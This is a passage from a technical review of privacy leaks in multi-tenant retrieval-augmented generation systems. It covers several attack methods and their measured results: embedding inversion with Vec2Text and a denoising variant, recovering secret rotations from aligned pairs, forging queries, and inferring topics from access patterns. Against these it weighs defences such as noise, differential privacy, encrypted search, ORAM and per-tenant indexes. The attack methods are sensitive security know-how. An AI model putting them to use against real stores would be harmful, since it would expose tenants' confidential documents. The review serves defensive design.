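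M² > 2

With M = 2, the port fees chunk scores (0.60 + 4)/5 = 0.92, and no legal chunk can score above 0.20. In an exact search, hidden chunks can no longer push permitted ones out of the results, as they did under post-filtering. But this guarantees only that permitted chunks rank first. A tenant with three chunks would still receive two of someone else's in a list of five, unless the system also applied a filter or a minimum score.

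A very large anchor shrinks the differences between permitted chunks by a factor of 1 + M². One published program sets the anchor at 10⁹ for a database that measures straight-line distance. When Nouyep and colleagues used that value with cosine similarity, the scores became too close for the computer to distinguish and recall fell to 0.02.

### Why extra steps don't hide the rotation

In *Trans-RAG*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) propose a more elaborate transformation for organisations that share a search system. It puts each vector through three rounds of steps that reorder the coordinates, add noise, bend the values slightly and rotate the result. A 256-bit key determines every step. Liu and colleagues argue that nobody can feasibly reconstruct a vector without the key.

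In the tests, vectors from different organisations were on average 89.90° apart, and 99.81% of cross-organisation pairs had a similarity below 0.1. This shows that the organisations' vectors are well separated, but not that the transformation is hard to learn, since plain random rotations would also produce angles close to 90°. Search quality fell by 3.5% on nDCG@10, a measure from 0 to 1 of how well a system ranks its top ten results.

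The argument for infeasibility is that an attacker would have to work out the reorderings, rotations and noise together. But an attacker needs only their combined effect. Reordering coordinates preserves inner products just as a rotation does, and any series of such steps amounts to a single matrix. The bending function is

f(x) = tanh(βx)/β

and with Trans-RAG's setting of β = 0.1 it is nearly a straight line. It turns 0.1 into 0.099997 and 1 into 0.997. What remains is close to one matrix with a constant shift and some noise, and least squares can estimate that from aligned pairs. Here an aligned pair is a vector and its protected form.

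### Recovering vectors and forging queries

Nouyep and colleagues tested this on three mechanisms, using published code for each:

- Trans-RAG.
- Key-parametrized dimension augmentation, which gives each policy an anchor but uses the same rotation for all of them.
- Distance-comparison-preserving encryption (DCPE), which scales the vectors, reorders their coordinates with a secret key and adds bounded noise. The server can still tell which of two vectors is closer to a third, unless the distances are nearly equal.

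They also tested Trans-RAG followed by augmentation. The encoders produced vectors of 384, 768 and 1,024 numbers.

In three runs on 3,600 medical documents under nine policies, none of the four protected configurations returned a forbidden chunk. Without protection, every query returned at least one, and about 86% of all returned chunks were forbidden. Protection also raised recall from 0.28 to 0.44, the same as filtering before the search. On a separate collection, the protected systems returned 91–100% of the top ten results that an unprotected system returned.

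Nouyep and colleagues tested the attacks with 300 questions on 3,500 chunks under a single policy. The attacker estimated the transformation from aligned pairs, then either reversed it to reconstruct the original vectors or applied it to a new question to forge a query. An attack succeeded if its top ten results overlapped by at least 80% with those from the true transformation. The table gives the number of pairs needed for each of the three vector lengths.

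| Mechanism | Pairs to reconstruct vectors | Pairs to forge queries |
|---|---|---|
| Trans-RAG | 300 / 300 / 400 | 500 / 1,000 / 1,800 |
| Dimension augmentation | 300 / 200 / 300 | 300 / 200 / 300 |
| DCPE | 300 / 300 / 400 | 500 / 1,000 / 1,200 |
| Trans-RAG with augmentation | 200 / 200 / 400 | 500 / 1,000 / 1,800 |

The tests increased the number of pairs in steps of 100 or more and used one sample, so the difference between 200 and 300 means little. The same estimator also needed 300 pairs on unprotected 384-number vectors, which suggests that the transformations did almost nothing to make reconstruction harder.

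Longer vectors didn't help much against reconstruction because embeddings don't use all their dimensions equally. For the three encoders, 159, 182 and 291 directions held 90% of the variation, and the attacker mainly has to learn how the transformation changes those directions. Forging a query takes more pairs when the whole transformation is secret, because the forged query has to match the target's real stored vectors.

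Noise limited the accuracy of the reconstruction. Even with 3,500 pairs, the most tested, the overlap was only 86–94% for Trans-RAG, DCPE and the combination, compared with 100% for augmentation alone. Nouyep and colleagues didn't turn the reconstructed vectors back into text. Since they assume a public encoder, an attacker could try Vec2Text on those vectors, though the remaining error might make the wording less accurate.

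### Where the pairs would come from

These attacks rest on the strong assumption that the attacker, who has no right to read the target's documents, holds hundreds of aligned pairs from them. Nouyep and colleagues suppose that the pairs come from collusion with the database provider. But the provider sees only the protected vectors, so someone must also know the matching texts, perhaps because the target stores published documents or standard contracts, or because a log leaked.

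Giving each tenant its own secret rotation does make those pairs harder to get, because finance's chunks then reveal only finance's rotation. If all tenants share one rotation, the finance analyst can learn it from finance's own chunks and a stolen backup. *SHARD* (Kurilenko, 2026) measured how many pairs an attacker needs when each vector has 192 numbers. With 50 pairs, the attacker picked the right document out of 10,000 in 72% of cases, and with 100 pairs in every case. With 192 pairs, the attacker recovered the rotation almost exactly.

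Dimension augmentation loses most of this benefit because its rotation is the same for everyone. The analyst can learn the rotation from 200–300 of finance's own pairs, and a single pair from the legal department then reveals its anchor.

An attacker who forges a query also needs a way to send it to the database without going through the trusted server. Nouyep and colleagues suggest that the server authenticate transformed queries, which would block this route on the live system but wouldn't stop a thief from searching a stolen copy of the database.

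Kurilenko tried to make pairs less useful by giving each group of similar chunks its own key. Part of each vector stays unrotated so that the search can find the right groups. The attacker needed 32 pairs to identify at least 90% of hidden vectors with one group, and 8,192 with 256 groups. The attacker still needed only 32–36 pairs per group, so someone who knows a few dozen documents on one subject could break the group that holds them.

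### Seeing which vectors belong together

Nouyep and colleagues tested one attack that needs neither pairs nor keys. They ran k-means, a standard clustering method, on the stored vectors and compared the clusters with the true policies. Agreement was 0.97–1.00 for all the protected stores and about 0 for the unprotected one, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

An encoder's vectors cluster around a common average, and each policy's key moves that average to a different place. The separation that keeps tenants out of each other's results therefore also lets anyone who can read the vectors group them by tenant.

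Clustering reveals how many chunks each tenant has and which ones belong together, but no names or text. Many databases already store a readable tenant label beside each vector, and anyone who can read their storage learns nothing new from clustering. The leak matters when an operator has hidden the labels.

Nouyep and colleagues also suggest changing keys regularly, which would limit the number of pairs available for each key. However, a new rotation leaves the inner products among a tenant's vectors unchanged, so a thief with two backups can look for the same pattern of inner products in both. Kurilenko matched 99.9% of records this way in two copies of 10,000 documents, each with its own set of 64 keys. When the copies shared only half their documents, the rate fell to 27–29%.

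### Why a little noise stops the standard attack

The simplest noise defence adds a random number from a normal (Gaussian) distribution to each coordinate. A common choice for vectors of length 1 is a standard deviation of σ = 0.01. The noise moves a vector of 768 numbers by about

σ√d = 0.01 × √768 ≈ 0.28

which is more than a quarter of its length. Yet the noise spreads over 768 directions, and only the part along the question's direction changes the score. That part is usually about 0.01, so a similarity of 0.96 typically ends up between 0.95 and 0.97.

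When Seputis and colleagues repeated the original Vec2Text noise experiment at levels from 0.001 to 1, they also found that 0.01 gave the best balance between search quality and protection. In *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026), noise lowered Vec2Text's BLEU score by 27–86 points.

That paper's own defence stores the vectors of questions generated from each document. It lowered BLEU by up to a further 5 points, but the test compared the attacker's output with the document, not the generated question, so an attacker who recovered the question perfectly would still get a low score. The test also covered only attackers who didn't know about the defence.

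### An attacker who removes the noise

*Denoising-Aware Inversion* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests an attacker who knows that the operator adds Gaussian noise. It first explains why Vec2Text fails. If Vec2Text's guess and the target both pass through the noisy system, the difference between their vectors includes noise from both, with a combined length of about √2 × 0.28 ≈ 0.39. As the guess improves, the real difference shrinks, and noise makes up most of the measured difference.

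Their attack trains a network h to clean a noisy vector y before Vec2Text uses it. Normally, training such a network requires clean examples to aim for. Wang and colleagues assume the attacker has none, so they minimise a quantity that needs only noisy vectors:

|h(y) − y|² + 2σ² · div h(y) − dσ²

The first term keeps the output close to the input. The second measures how strongly the output follows small changes in the input and penalises a network that copies the noise. On average, the sum equals the squared error against the clean vector, which the attacker never sees.

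They trained on up to seven million texts and tested reconstructions of up to 32 tokens. With noise of 0.01, the results for two open encoders were:

| Attack | GTR-base, BLEU | GTR-base, word overlap (F1) | GTE-base, BLEU | GTE-base, word overlap (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vec2Text trained on clean vectors | 13.5 | 0.50 | 8.5 | 0.32 |
| Vec2Text trained on noisy vectors | 19.2 | 0.58 | 12.5 | 0.40 |
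| Vec2Text with noise removal | 48.8 | 0.77 | 31.5 | 0.63 |
| Vec2Text without any noise | 62.5 | 0.87 | 43.9 | 0.76 |

Removing the noise restored most of the reconstruction accuracy lost to the defence, and it also worked on text unlike the training data. On medical exam questions, BLEU was 48.7 after noise removal, compared with 66.9 for clean vectors. On news articles, which were longer, the scores were 7.9 and 10.2.

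Keeping the noise level secret would not help much. An attacker can estimate it to within about 1% by sending the same text ten times. A network trained for noise of 0.01 still reached a BLEU score of 39.7 when the noise was 0.02.

Many RAG systems could face a stronger attacker than Wang and colleagues assumed. If the encoder is public, the attacker can embed texts without noise and train directly on clean and noisy versions of the same vector. Wang and colleagues didn't measure search quality, so the evidence that noise of 0.01 preserves it comes from the earlier experiments.

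### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy sets the amount of noise from a formal guarantee. For a single vector, a random procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two texts x and x′ and any set S of possible outputs,

P[A(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[A(x′) ∈ S] + δ

When ε is small, the noisy vector is almost as likely to have come from any other text. Suppose a storage reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a chunk is about Halden Marine. If we ignore the tiny allowance δ, a vector released with ε = 1 can raise that estimate to at most 23%, whatever attack the reader uses.

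This form of the guarantee doesn't hide that a record exists, and it doesn't protect the questions users send. If ten chunks mention the purchase, each has its own guarantee, but together they can reveal more. Repeated noisy copies of one vector can also reveal more together, because averaging them removes noise.

Kurilenko tested how much noise the guarantee requires for eight combinations of encoder and dataset, with δ = 10⁻⁶. The last column shows how often an attacker could match a noisy vector to its clean original among up to 5,000 candidates.

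| ε | Noise per coordinate (σ) | Search quality (nDCG@10) | Correct matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.45 | At most 0.011 | About 0% |
| 512 | 0.072 | 0.017–0.062 | 96.2–99.5% |
| 32,768 | 0.0080 | 0.297–0.675 | 99.5–100% |

No noise setting kept search useful while preventing matching. As noise increased, search failed before matching did, because search must rank documents whose similarities to the question may differ by only a few hundredths, while a noisy vector usually stays much closer to its own original than to anything else. Matching requires a guess at the text, as when the storage reader embeds one version of the memo for each rival.

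Kurilenko's formula gives an ε of about 21,000 for the usual noise of 0.01. The guarantee then allows the attacker's odds to grow by a factor of e²¹⁰⁰⁰, which is effectively no limit. An operator who advertises differentially private embeddings should therefore state ε and what counts as a neighbouring record.

### Noise aimed in chosen directions

Plain Gaussian noise is spread equally across all dimensions of a vector. The SPARSE defence, from *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2026), adds more noise to the dimensions that reveal what the user wants to hide. Across six datasets, the paper reports less leakage and better results on other tasks than with two differential privacy methods. It also extends the formal privacy guarantee to this uneven noise. The operator has to know in advance which facts are sensitive, which is easier for patients' names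 than for everything a legal department might store.

Tang, Jiang and Niu (2025), in *TextCrafter*, train a network to choose the noise. The network proposes a change to the vector, and a second network picks a direction that the change must avoid. The system removes the part of the change along that direction and scales the rest to a fixed length. Training rewards changes that keep the vector close to the original and to the centre of a group of vectors, and that make a classifier less likely to detect personal information.

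On four datasets, TextCrafter reduced Vec2Text's BLEU score to below 3. Classifiers were 74.5–79% accurate on the protected vectors, compared with 86–98.5% on unprotected vectors and 63–73% on vectors with Gaussian noise of 0.1 per coordinate. TextCrafter's learned noise therefore lowered accuracy by 11.5 to 23 percentage points, less than random noise of similar size did.

These results provide little evidence about search quality. TextCrafter moved each vector by 2.5, about nine times as far as Gaussian noise of 0.01. Sorting texts into a few categories can still work after a change that large, but ranking thousands of chunks may not. In Kurilenko's test, random noise of 0.072, which moves a 768-number vector by only 2.0, left search almost useless. Tang and colleagues also assumed that the attacker had neither of the defence's networks. An attacker who could send texts through the protected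 system might train on its outputs, as Wang and colleagues did with Gaussian noise.

### Rounding and shortening the vectors

Many operators already round vectors to save space, and Seputis and colleagues tested whether this protects the text. They multiplied each vector so that its largest value became 127, rounded every coordinate to a whole number, and scaled it back for searching. On five datasets, nDCG@10 changed by at most 0.005, while Vec2Text's BLEU score fell:

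| Dataset | BLEU before rounding | BLEU after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| ArguAna | 59.1 | 19.0 |
| FiQA | 38.5 | 16.0 |
| NFCorpus | 63.1 | 20.7 |
| Quora | 35.9 | 27.3 |
| SciFact | 56.6 | 24.2 |

The attack in this test was not adapted to rounding. Seputis and colleagues warn that an attacker who trained on rounded vectors could regain some of the performance lost to rounding. The size of the rounding errors suggests that the attacker could regain much of it. In a vector of length 1, this rounding changes a coordinate by at most 1/254, or about 0.004, and Wang and colleagues' attack still reached a BLEU score of 49.3 with Gaussian noise of 0.005. The comparison is only a guide because rounding errors have a different pattern from Gaussian noise.

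Coarser compression removes more information, but search needs some of it. Kurilenko replaced pieces of each vector with entries from a codebook. Compressing vectors of 192 numbers to 48 bytes each preserved 67% of each document's ten nearest neighbours, while compressing them to 24 bytes preserved 38%. The experiment didn't attempt to recover text.

Truncation keeps only some of a vector's coordinates. Kurilenko rotated GTR-base vectors so that the coordinates with the most variation came first, then shortened them and ran Vec2Text on them. Word overlap with the original text was about 0.67 with all 768 coordinates, 0.54 with the first 384 and 0.33 with the first 192. Each figure comes from only 12 news texts, and the attacker knew the rotation.

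In separate search tests with two other encoders, keeping half the coordinates lowered nDCG@10 by 0 to 0.053. Dropping half the coordinates can therefore noticeably harm search while leaving most of the recoverable words exposed.

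## What does encrypted vector search still reveal?

An attacker can partly undo rotation and noise. Proper encryption turns a vector into data that looks random to anyone without the key. How much this helps depends on when the system decrypts it.

Disk encryption protects a stolen disk or a backup stored apart from its key. It doesn't help while the database is answering queries, because a hosting company or an intruder on the machine can copy the decrypted vectors from memory.

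Encrypted vector search is meant to close this gap by finding the nearest vectors without decrypting any of them on the server. The host can still observe the server's activity during a search, and most designs run faster by revealing more to the host.

### Arithmetic on hidden numbers

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers and return a result that only the key holder can read. A simple version works for addition. Suppose a lawyer hides 4 by adding a secret 50, and 3 by adding a secret 20. The server adds 54 and 23 to get 77, and the lawyer subtracts 70 to recover the sum, 7. Schemes that can also multiply are much more complicated, but they let a server compute inner products. The server would compute an encrypted 24 from an encrypted question (4, 3) and an encrypted legal chunk (3, 4).

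This arithmetic is too slow to run on every vector in a very large store. Isozaki, Bratina and Kim (2026), in *Billion-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search under Fully Homomorphic Encryption on a Single GPU*, searched 1.39 billion image vectors by scoring only a small part of them. They divided the vectors into a million small clusters and grouped these into about 1,000 large ones. A search has four steps:

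1. The user's software encrypts the query. The server scores it against the centres of all the large clusters and returns encrypted scores.
2. The user's software decrypts the scores, picks the best 16 large clusters and requests the roughly 18,000 small clusters inside them. The server scores those centres.
3. The user's software picks the best 32 or 64 small clusters, and the server scores the vectors they contain.
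4. The user's software decrypts these last scores and keeps the top ten.

On one GPU, a search took 6.1 seconds and returned the right image in the top ten 90% of the time. A lighter setting took 1.8 seconds and did so 78% of the time. These times exclude network transfer and decryption by the user.

Storage is a bigger obstacle. An encrypted vector takes 51–102 kilobytes, compared with about 2 kilobytes for an unencrypted vector of 512 numbers, so the full collection would need 71–142 terabytes. To avoid this, the prototype stored the vectors unencrypted and encrypted them only when needed. This made it possible to measure the speed of the protected design, but left the stored database unprotected.

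### What a leakage profile lists

Designs that need less computation use encryption that roughly preserves distances, such as distance-comparison-preserving encryption (DCPE), so the server can search an ordinary graph index of encrypted vectors. The leakage profile of such a design defines the facts L(D, Q) that the host can learn for a database D and a series of queries Q. A full security proof would show that the host can learn nothing else.

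*Efficient Privacy-Preserving Range Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2027; released in August 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of what its design reveals. The design handles searches limited to a numerical range, such as a search for contracts from March that resemble a given one. The paper relies on earlier security results for the design's parts and lists what combining them adds to the leakage, but it doesn't prove that the list is complete for the whole design.

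The data owner arranges the dates in a tree of nested intervals and builds a separate graph, or sub-index, for each interval. The user's software holds the tree and converts a date range such as "March" into a few sub-indexes, so the server never receives a date. The server searches those sub-indexes using DCPE, then ranks the best candidates with a second scheme that reveals only which of two vectors is closer to the query.

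| What the host sees | What this can reveal |
|---|---|
| The number of vectors and their length | The size of the store and a shorter list of possible encoders |
| The links in every graph, and the distance between any two encrypted vectors | Which documents resemble each other |
| Which documents belong to which sub-index | Which documents have similar dates |
| Which sub-indexes a query opens | Every document in the requested range, and whether two queries' ranges overlap |
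| The search path, the candidates, their order and the final results | Which documents best match the query |

A thief with a single backup gets the first three rows. The last two require someone to watch the server answer queries.

The sub-indexes hide the dates but not how the documents are grouped by date. If the host knows when one contract in a small sub-index was signed, it can guess the approximate dates of the others.

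The encrypted distances may expose more than similarity. This version of DCPE scales each vector and adds noise but doesn't reorder the coordinates. Text vectors often have length 1. When they do, rescaling an encrypted vector to length 1 largely cancels the secret scaling and leaves the original vector plus noise. An attacker could then try the noise-removal attack that recovered text despite Gaussian noise. Wang and colleagues tested speed and search accuracy but did not test inversion.

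With about a million vectors, the design answered 68–1,288 queries a second at 95% recall, at least 100 times as many as alternatives that checked encrypted range values during the search. Wang and colleagues say it isn't strictly more secure than those alternatives, because it gains this speed by revealing the full set of documents in each range.

### Two questions that open the same clusters

Homomorphic search hides distances and scores, but the host still sees which clusters the user's software requests. Such records are called access patterns.

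Suppose the shipping company's lawyers send three encrypted questions. The first opens small clusters 12, 40 and 77, the second opens 12, 40 and 91, and the third opens 3, 55 and 68. The overlap between two questions is the number of clusters both open divided by the number of distinct clusters opened by either. It is 2/4 = 0.5 for the first two questions and 0 for the first and third.

The first two questions are therefore probably about the same subject. If the host later reads in the news that the company was negotiating a purchase when the first question arrived, it can guess that the second was also about a purchase.

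Isozaki and colleagues used 10,000 image queries to measure how much shared clusters reveal about the similarity between queries. Two random queries had an average cosine similarity of 0.44. The average was 0.54 for pairs that opened the same large cluster and 0.68 for pairs that opened the same small one, though only about 0.1% of pairs shared a small cluster. In a second collection, random queries had a similarity of 0.07, compared with 0.59 for those that shared a small cluster.

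Access patterns also reveal how the database is organised. If n_i queries open cluster i, n_j open cluster j and c_ij open both, the strength of their connection is

J_ij = c_ij / √(n_i n_j)

Isozaki and colleagues ranked clusters this way and recovered 72% of each large cluster's ten nearest neighbours, compared with about 1% by chance. They also worked out which small clusters belonged to the same large one, scoring 0.99 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They assumed the host could tell which requests came from the same search. That would be harder with many users searching at once.

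The user's software can request extra clusters as decoys, but if it picks new decoys each time, repeating a question exposes the real clusters. If the real clusters are 12 and 40, the host might see 12, 40, 5 and 63 the first time and 12, 40, 8 and 71 the second, with only the real ones appearing twice. Giving each cluster a fixed decoy avoids this. If cluster 12 always comes with 30, and 40 always comes with 66, repeating the question reveals nothing new.

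Fixed decoys reduce the leak, but the server has to score them too. These are the results for the more accurate setting, with vectors shortened to 256 numbers:

| Clusters requested at each level | Large clusters' neighbours recovered | Small clusters' neighbours recovered | Accuracy of grouping (0–1) | Seconds per search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 large, 64 small (no decoys) | 72% | 22% | 0.99 | 5.9 |
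| 64 | 6% | 22% | 0.80 | 8.3 |
| 128 | 2% | 5% | 0.65 | 15.3 |
| 256 | 1% | 0.7% | 0.46 | 29.7 |
| 512 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.28 | 57.7 |

A smaller store can avoid the problem by having the server compare each query with every vector, which makes every search look the same. In a separate test on 222,049 face vectors, this took 7.0 seconds with vectors shortened to 128 numbers. A tenant with a few hundred thousand chunks might find that acceptable for occasional searches.

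### From unnamed groups to topics

Access patterns show that two documents are related, but not what they are about. *More Than You Expect!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents SAGE, an attack designed to identify the topics. It works against encrypted search systems in which the host can recognise the same record across different results. A record's identifier can be meaningless or encrypted, as long as it stays the same. The attack needs no vectors, scores or rankings.

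In one example, five queries over seven encrypted medical records return records {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4}, {2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7} and {4, 5, 6}. For each pair of records, the attacker divides the number of queries that returned both by the number that returned either. Records 1 and 2 score 2/3, records 5 and 6 score 1, and records 4 and 5 score 1/4. The records therefore fall into two groups, 1–4 and 5–7.

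The attacker needs outside knowledge to name the groups. One version of SAGE uses the approximate share of records in each category. If the clinic has more heart patients than skin patients, the larger group is probably the heart patients. The other version starts with a few records whose categories are known and spreads those categories to records that often appear in the same results. Both versions require a complete list of the possible categories.

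Zhang and colleagues tested SAGE on news articles, online questions, medical exam questions and images. The attacker watched 2,000 queries, each returning 100 records. The table shows the share of records that each method placed in the right category.

| Dataset | Categories | Always guessing the most common | SAGE with category shares | SAGE with 1% of records known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 4 | 45.1% | 66.9% | 84.3% |
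| Yahoo Answers | 10 | 31.8% | 36.1% | 64.9% |
| MedMCQA | 21 | 9.6% | 7.3% | 47.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 5.3% | 1.9% | 27.8% |

Knowing only the category shares helps little. It did worse than simple guessing on two datasets, and even on AG News the results had a standard deviation of 18 percentage points across runs.

A few known records are much more useful to an attacker. On AG News, knowing 0.1% of the records, about 50 articles, was enough for 81.6% accuracy. With 1% known, the attack also identified the category of 87.4% of the queries. Most of this success comes from the leak itself rather than SAGE's more elaborate steps, since copying the category of the most closely connected known record was already right 79.8% of the time.

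In the shipping company's case, published contracts could serve as the known records. The host might then work out which of the remaining chunks concern acquisitions and notice when lawyers start asking about them, but it wouldn't learn the name Halden Marine. RAG systems tend to retrieve far fewer than 100 chunks, and the attack with known records generally became less accurate when queries returned only a few results.

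Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on Quiver, a vector database that uses DCPE. At the strongest noise setting, searches missed 23–31% of the correct results, but the attack with known records lost at most 0.7 percentage points. Noise that replaces one neighbour with another from the same topic harms search more than it harms the attack.

Replacing each identifier with a fixed pseudonym doesn't help, because the pattern stays the same. In a test that assumed new, unlinkable identifiers every 50–500 queries, the attack using category shares was less accurate than simple guessing on AG News and Yahoo Answers. The attack using known records also became much less accurate, unless the attacker could recognise those records after each change. The test didn't include a practical way to change the identifiers.

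### Hiding which records a search reads

SAGE doesn't apply to designs that hide which records a search reads. One such design is *Compass* (Zhu, Patel and colleagues, 2025), which uses Oblivious RAM, a method of reading remote storage that makes repeated reads of the same record look unrelated.

The server stores encrypted blocks in a tree, with each block on a random path from the root to a leaf. To read a block, the user's software downloads the whole path, assigns the block to a new random path, then re-encrypts everything and writes it back. If the lawyers read the same chunk twice, the host sees two random paths being read and can't tell whether they led to the same chunk.

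Compass stores a graph index this way, with one block for each vector and its links. The user's software calculates the distances and decides which links to follow, so the server only stores data. Reading every neighbour separately would take thousands of exchanges with the server. Compass therefore keeps a small compressed copy of the vectors on the user's side to choose promising neighbours, and fetches several likely next steps together. These two methods cut the average to between 8 and 16 exchanges per search.

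In a preprint, Zhu and colleagues reported delays of 0.05–0.09 seconds for personal-sized collections when the user and server were in the same region, and 0.77–1.03 seconds across regions. *Hybrid privacy-aware semantic search* (2026) gives a delay of about 1.3 seconds for the published system on 8.84 million web passages. For comparison, *MESS* (2026) reports 20–373 seconds and 209–783 megabytes per query for a homomorphic cluster search on three datasets.

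Compass still reveals roughly how much data each user has, when requests arrive, and whether each request is a search, an insertion or a deletion. A host could notice, for example, that the legal department uploaded a lot of material the week before a board meeting. Each user also has a separate index, and Zhu and colleagues didn't focus on sharing data. A department whose staff search the same files would therefore need a way to share keys and keep track of the moving blocks.

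Private information retrieval is another way to hide which record someone fetches. In one simple form, the user's software sends an encrypted list containing a 1 for the wanted record and a 0 for every other. The server multiplies each record r_i by its encrypted entry b_i and adds the results:

Σ b_i r_i

Every term except the wanted record becomes zero, but the server can't tell which record that is because it has processed them all. The user has to know which record to ask for, so private information retrieval can't search by meaning on its own. Pacmann solves this by having the user's software follow a graph, fetching pieces of it privately. Private information retrieval hides the request but not the database, so the operator would have to encrypt the documents separately.

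### A reported attack success rate of zero

*Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhou, Feng and Yang, 2025) reports that ten leakage attacks all failed against its system, SAG, in tests on emails, medical conversations, legal summaries and financial news. SAG encrypts each user's chunks and vectors with that user's keys before storing them. When the user logs in and asks a question, the server decrypts that user's private store, adds the public documents and runs an ordinary search.

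SAG searches vectors that are readable in the server's memory, not encrypted ones. Its encryption works more like disk encryption with a separate key for each user, which protects well against a stolen backup. SAG's security proof assumes that a hardware enclave, an isolated part of the processor and memory, protects the keys and intermediate calculations from the host. Zhu and colleagues avoided enclaves because researchers have found many side channels in them.

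The zero success rate that Zhou and colleagues report applies only to attackers who hadn't logged in to the private store. For each type of text, they used 100 samples, 90 public and 10 private. They used seven attacks to try to make the language model repeat private text, and an eighth to test whether a given text was in its documents. All eight failed because the attacker could search only the public store.

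The other two attacks used the inversion models Vec2Text and GEIA. The researchers converted encrypted bytes into numbers and gave them to the models. Properly encrypted data looks random, so the attacks were almost certain to fail. None of the tests covered data in memory, response times or access patterns.

SAG may also be too slow for a large store, because it decrypts all of a user's private chunks before searching. Decrypting ten chunks took 0.003–0.006 seconds, depending on the version. If the time per additional chunk stayed the same, 100,000 chunks would take about 23–49 seconds. Zhou and colleagues warn that the design is poorly suited to a shared index that compares different users' content.

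### A co-tenant who asks ordinary questions

Encryption protects data from people without the key, but a co-tenant uses the system as intended and receives decrypted results. If the shipping company encrypted its shared index but still filtered after the search, the finance analyst could learn about hidden chunks from missing results. The analyst could also learn about them from response times if they changed how long a search took.

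A shared key could make the leakage worse. In the billion-scale system, the user's software decrypts a score for every vector in the clusters it opens, which is safe because the user owns the whole database. If all tenants shared one database and one key, the analyst's software would receive exact or nearly exact scores for legal's chunks, and with enough different questions the analyst could solve for the chunks' vectors. Wang and colleagues also give every authorised user the full keys, and they assume that no user passes the keys to the host.

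Each tenant therefore needs its own key and its own encrypted index. Even then, an outside embedding provider still receives the text.

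## Which ways of separating tenants close which leaks, and at what cost?

Giving each tenant a separate index helps even without encryption, because one tenant's search never reaches another's vectors. Operators can also separate tenants only partly, or go further and give each tenant its own encoder. Sharing more between tenants saves memory but leaves more channels through which information can leak.

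### One index, filtered after the search

The design that shares the most keeps all tenants' chunks in one index and removes forbidden chunks from the results. Tenants share the encoder, its caches, the index and any keyword statistics, so a tenant can try every channel through which another tenant's data could leak.

This design stores each vector only once, but searches can be slow, because finding k permitted chunks takes about k/p candidates when the user can read a share p of the chunks. *HONEYBEE* (Zhong, Lentz and colleagues, 2025) measured this in pgvector with 1,000 simulated users and 100 roles, which are sets of permissions such as "HR" or "manager". In one test, users could read 3.6% of the documents on average. At that share, finding 10 permitted chunks takes about 10/0.036 ≈ 278 candidates, and finding 100 takes about 2,780.

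Searches for 100 results needed a depth of more than 3,000 to keep recall high, but databases such as pgvector usually allow at most 1,000. An operator who stays within that limit and doesn't let the search continue will lose results, and a co-tenant can count the missing ones.

Using the average share assumes that permitted documents are spread evenly. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that they ignored any link between a question and the user's permissions. That is reasonable for predicting average speed, but a co-tenant would exploit that link. The finance analyst's question about Halden Marine is closest to the legal department's chunks, where the permitted share is much lower than average.

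The permission check itself can slow a database only slightly. *ARCADE* (Yelisetty, Sural and Nagarakatte, 2026) connected two databases to an external permission service and lost less than 3.9% of throughput in MySQL and 1.3% in PostgreSQL. These results come from a standard benchmark of business transactions, not from vector search, where the extra candidates add most of the overhead.

### One index, filtered during the search

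A database can instead check permission for each vector as the search reaches it, and keep searching until it finds enough the user may read. Memory use stays about the same, and users get a full list of results more often. ACORN, an index designed for this kind of search, kept recall high in Zhong and colleagues' tests even when users could read only about 3% of the documents.

When a shared index is filtered during the search, the search still passes through vectors the tenant cannot read. Those vectors can affect its path and duration, and it wastes time on them. *Curator* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that this kind of index was on average 37.2 times slower than separate indexes. Most tenants in the paper's image collection could read less than 5% of the vectors. The shared index also divided up the collection to suit all tenants' vectors together, rather than those of any one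 tenant.

The Curator index matched the speed of separate per-tenant indexes while using about as much memory as a shared one. It arranges all tenants' vectors in one tree of clusters, and each tenant's search skips branches where that tenant has no documents. This should greatly reduce the time a search spends near vectors the tenant cannot access, but the clusters still depend on every tenant's data.

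Curator also uses a Bloom filter to record which tenants use each branch. A Bloom filter is a compact list that sometimes reports a tenant who isn't on it. Whether that happens depends on which other tenants are on the list, so they could occasionally cause a search to go down a branch that is empty for the tenant searching. The effect is probably tiny, but it shows how saving memory can create a new dependence between tenants.

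### Partitions that several roles share

HoneyBee, Zhong and colleagues' system, lets the operator choose how much memory to use for separation. It starts with all documents in one partition, then repeatedly splits the largest partition by moving out the role that saves the most search time relative to the extra memory required. If roles on both sides need a document, each side gets a copy. The splitting stops when it reaches the memory limit or no longer helps.

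HoneyBee found ten results six times as fast as PostgreSQL's row-level security at the same recall of 0.95, using 1.4 times the memory of a shared index. For 100 results, it was 13.5 times as fast and used 1.24 times the memory. Both tests used a strict hierarchy in which each user had one role. When the researchers assigned permissions at random, HoneyBee was only 1.3 times as fast and used 1.9 times the memory.

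A co-tenant's search can't reveal anything about a partition it never enters. Within a partition, however, HoneyBee filters only after the search, so hidden chunks can still take up places in the search results and add to search time. HoneyBee groups roles into partitions based only on speed and memory, so finance and legal could end up together. To protect confidentiality, an operator would have to add a rule that keeps such roles apart.

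Copying vectors into several partitions also gives someone who can read the storage more places to find them. When the legal department deletes a memo, the system has to remove its vectors from every partition that holds them, and a deleted vector can remain in each partition's index file.

### One index per tenant

If each role has its own partition with only the documents it may read, a search never meets a hidden chunk. The memory this takes, relative to a single index, is roughly

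(sum of the sizes of all indexes) / (number of different vectors)

The result depends on how many tenants share each document. Zhong and colleagues compared one index per role with one index per combination of roles, which spares users with several roles from searching several indexes:

| Permissions in the test | Average share a user could read | Memory, one index per role | Memory, one index per combination |
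|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy, one role per user | 3.6% | 3.5× | 3.5× |
| Random, a few roles per user | 5.4% | 3.8× | 74.9× |
| Job functions, up to 3 roles per user | 12.8% | 7.0× | 134× |
| Job functions, up to 9 roles per user | 28.5% | 7.0× | 408× |

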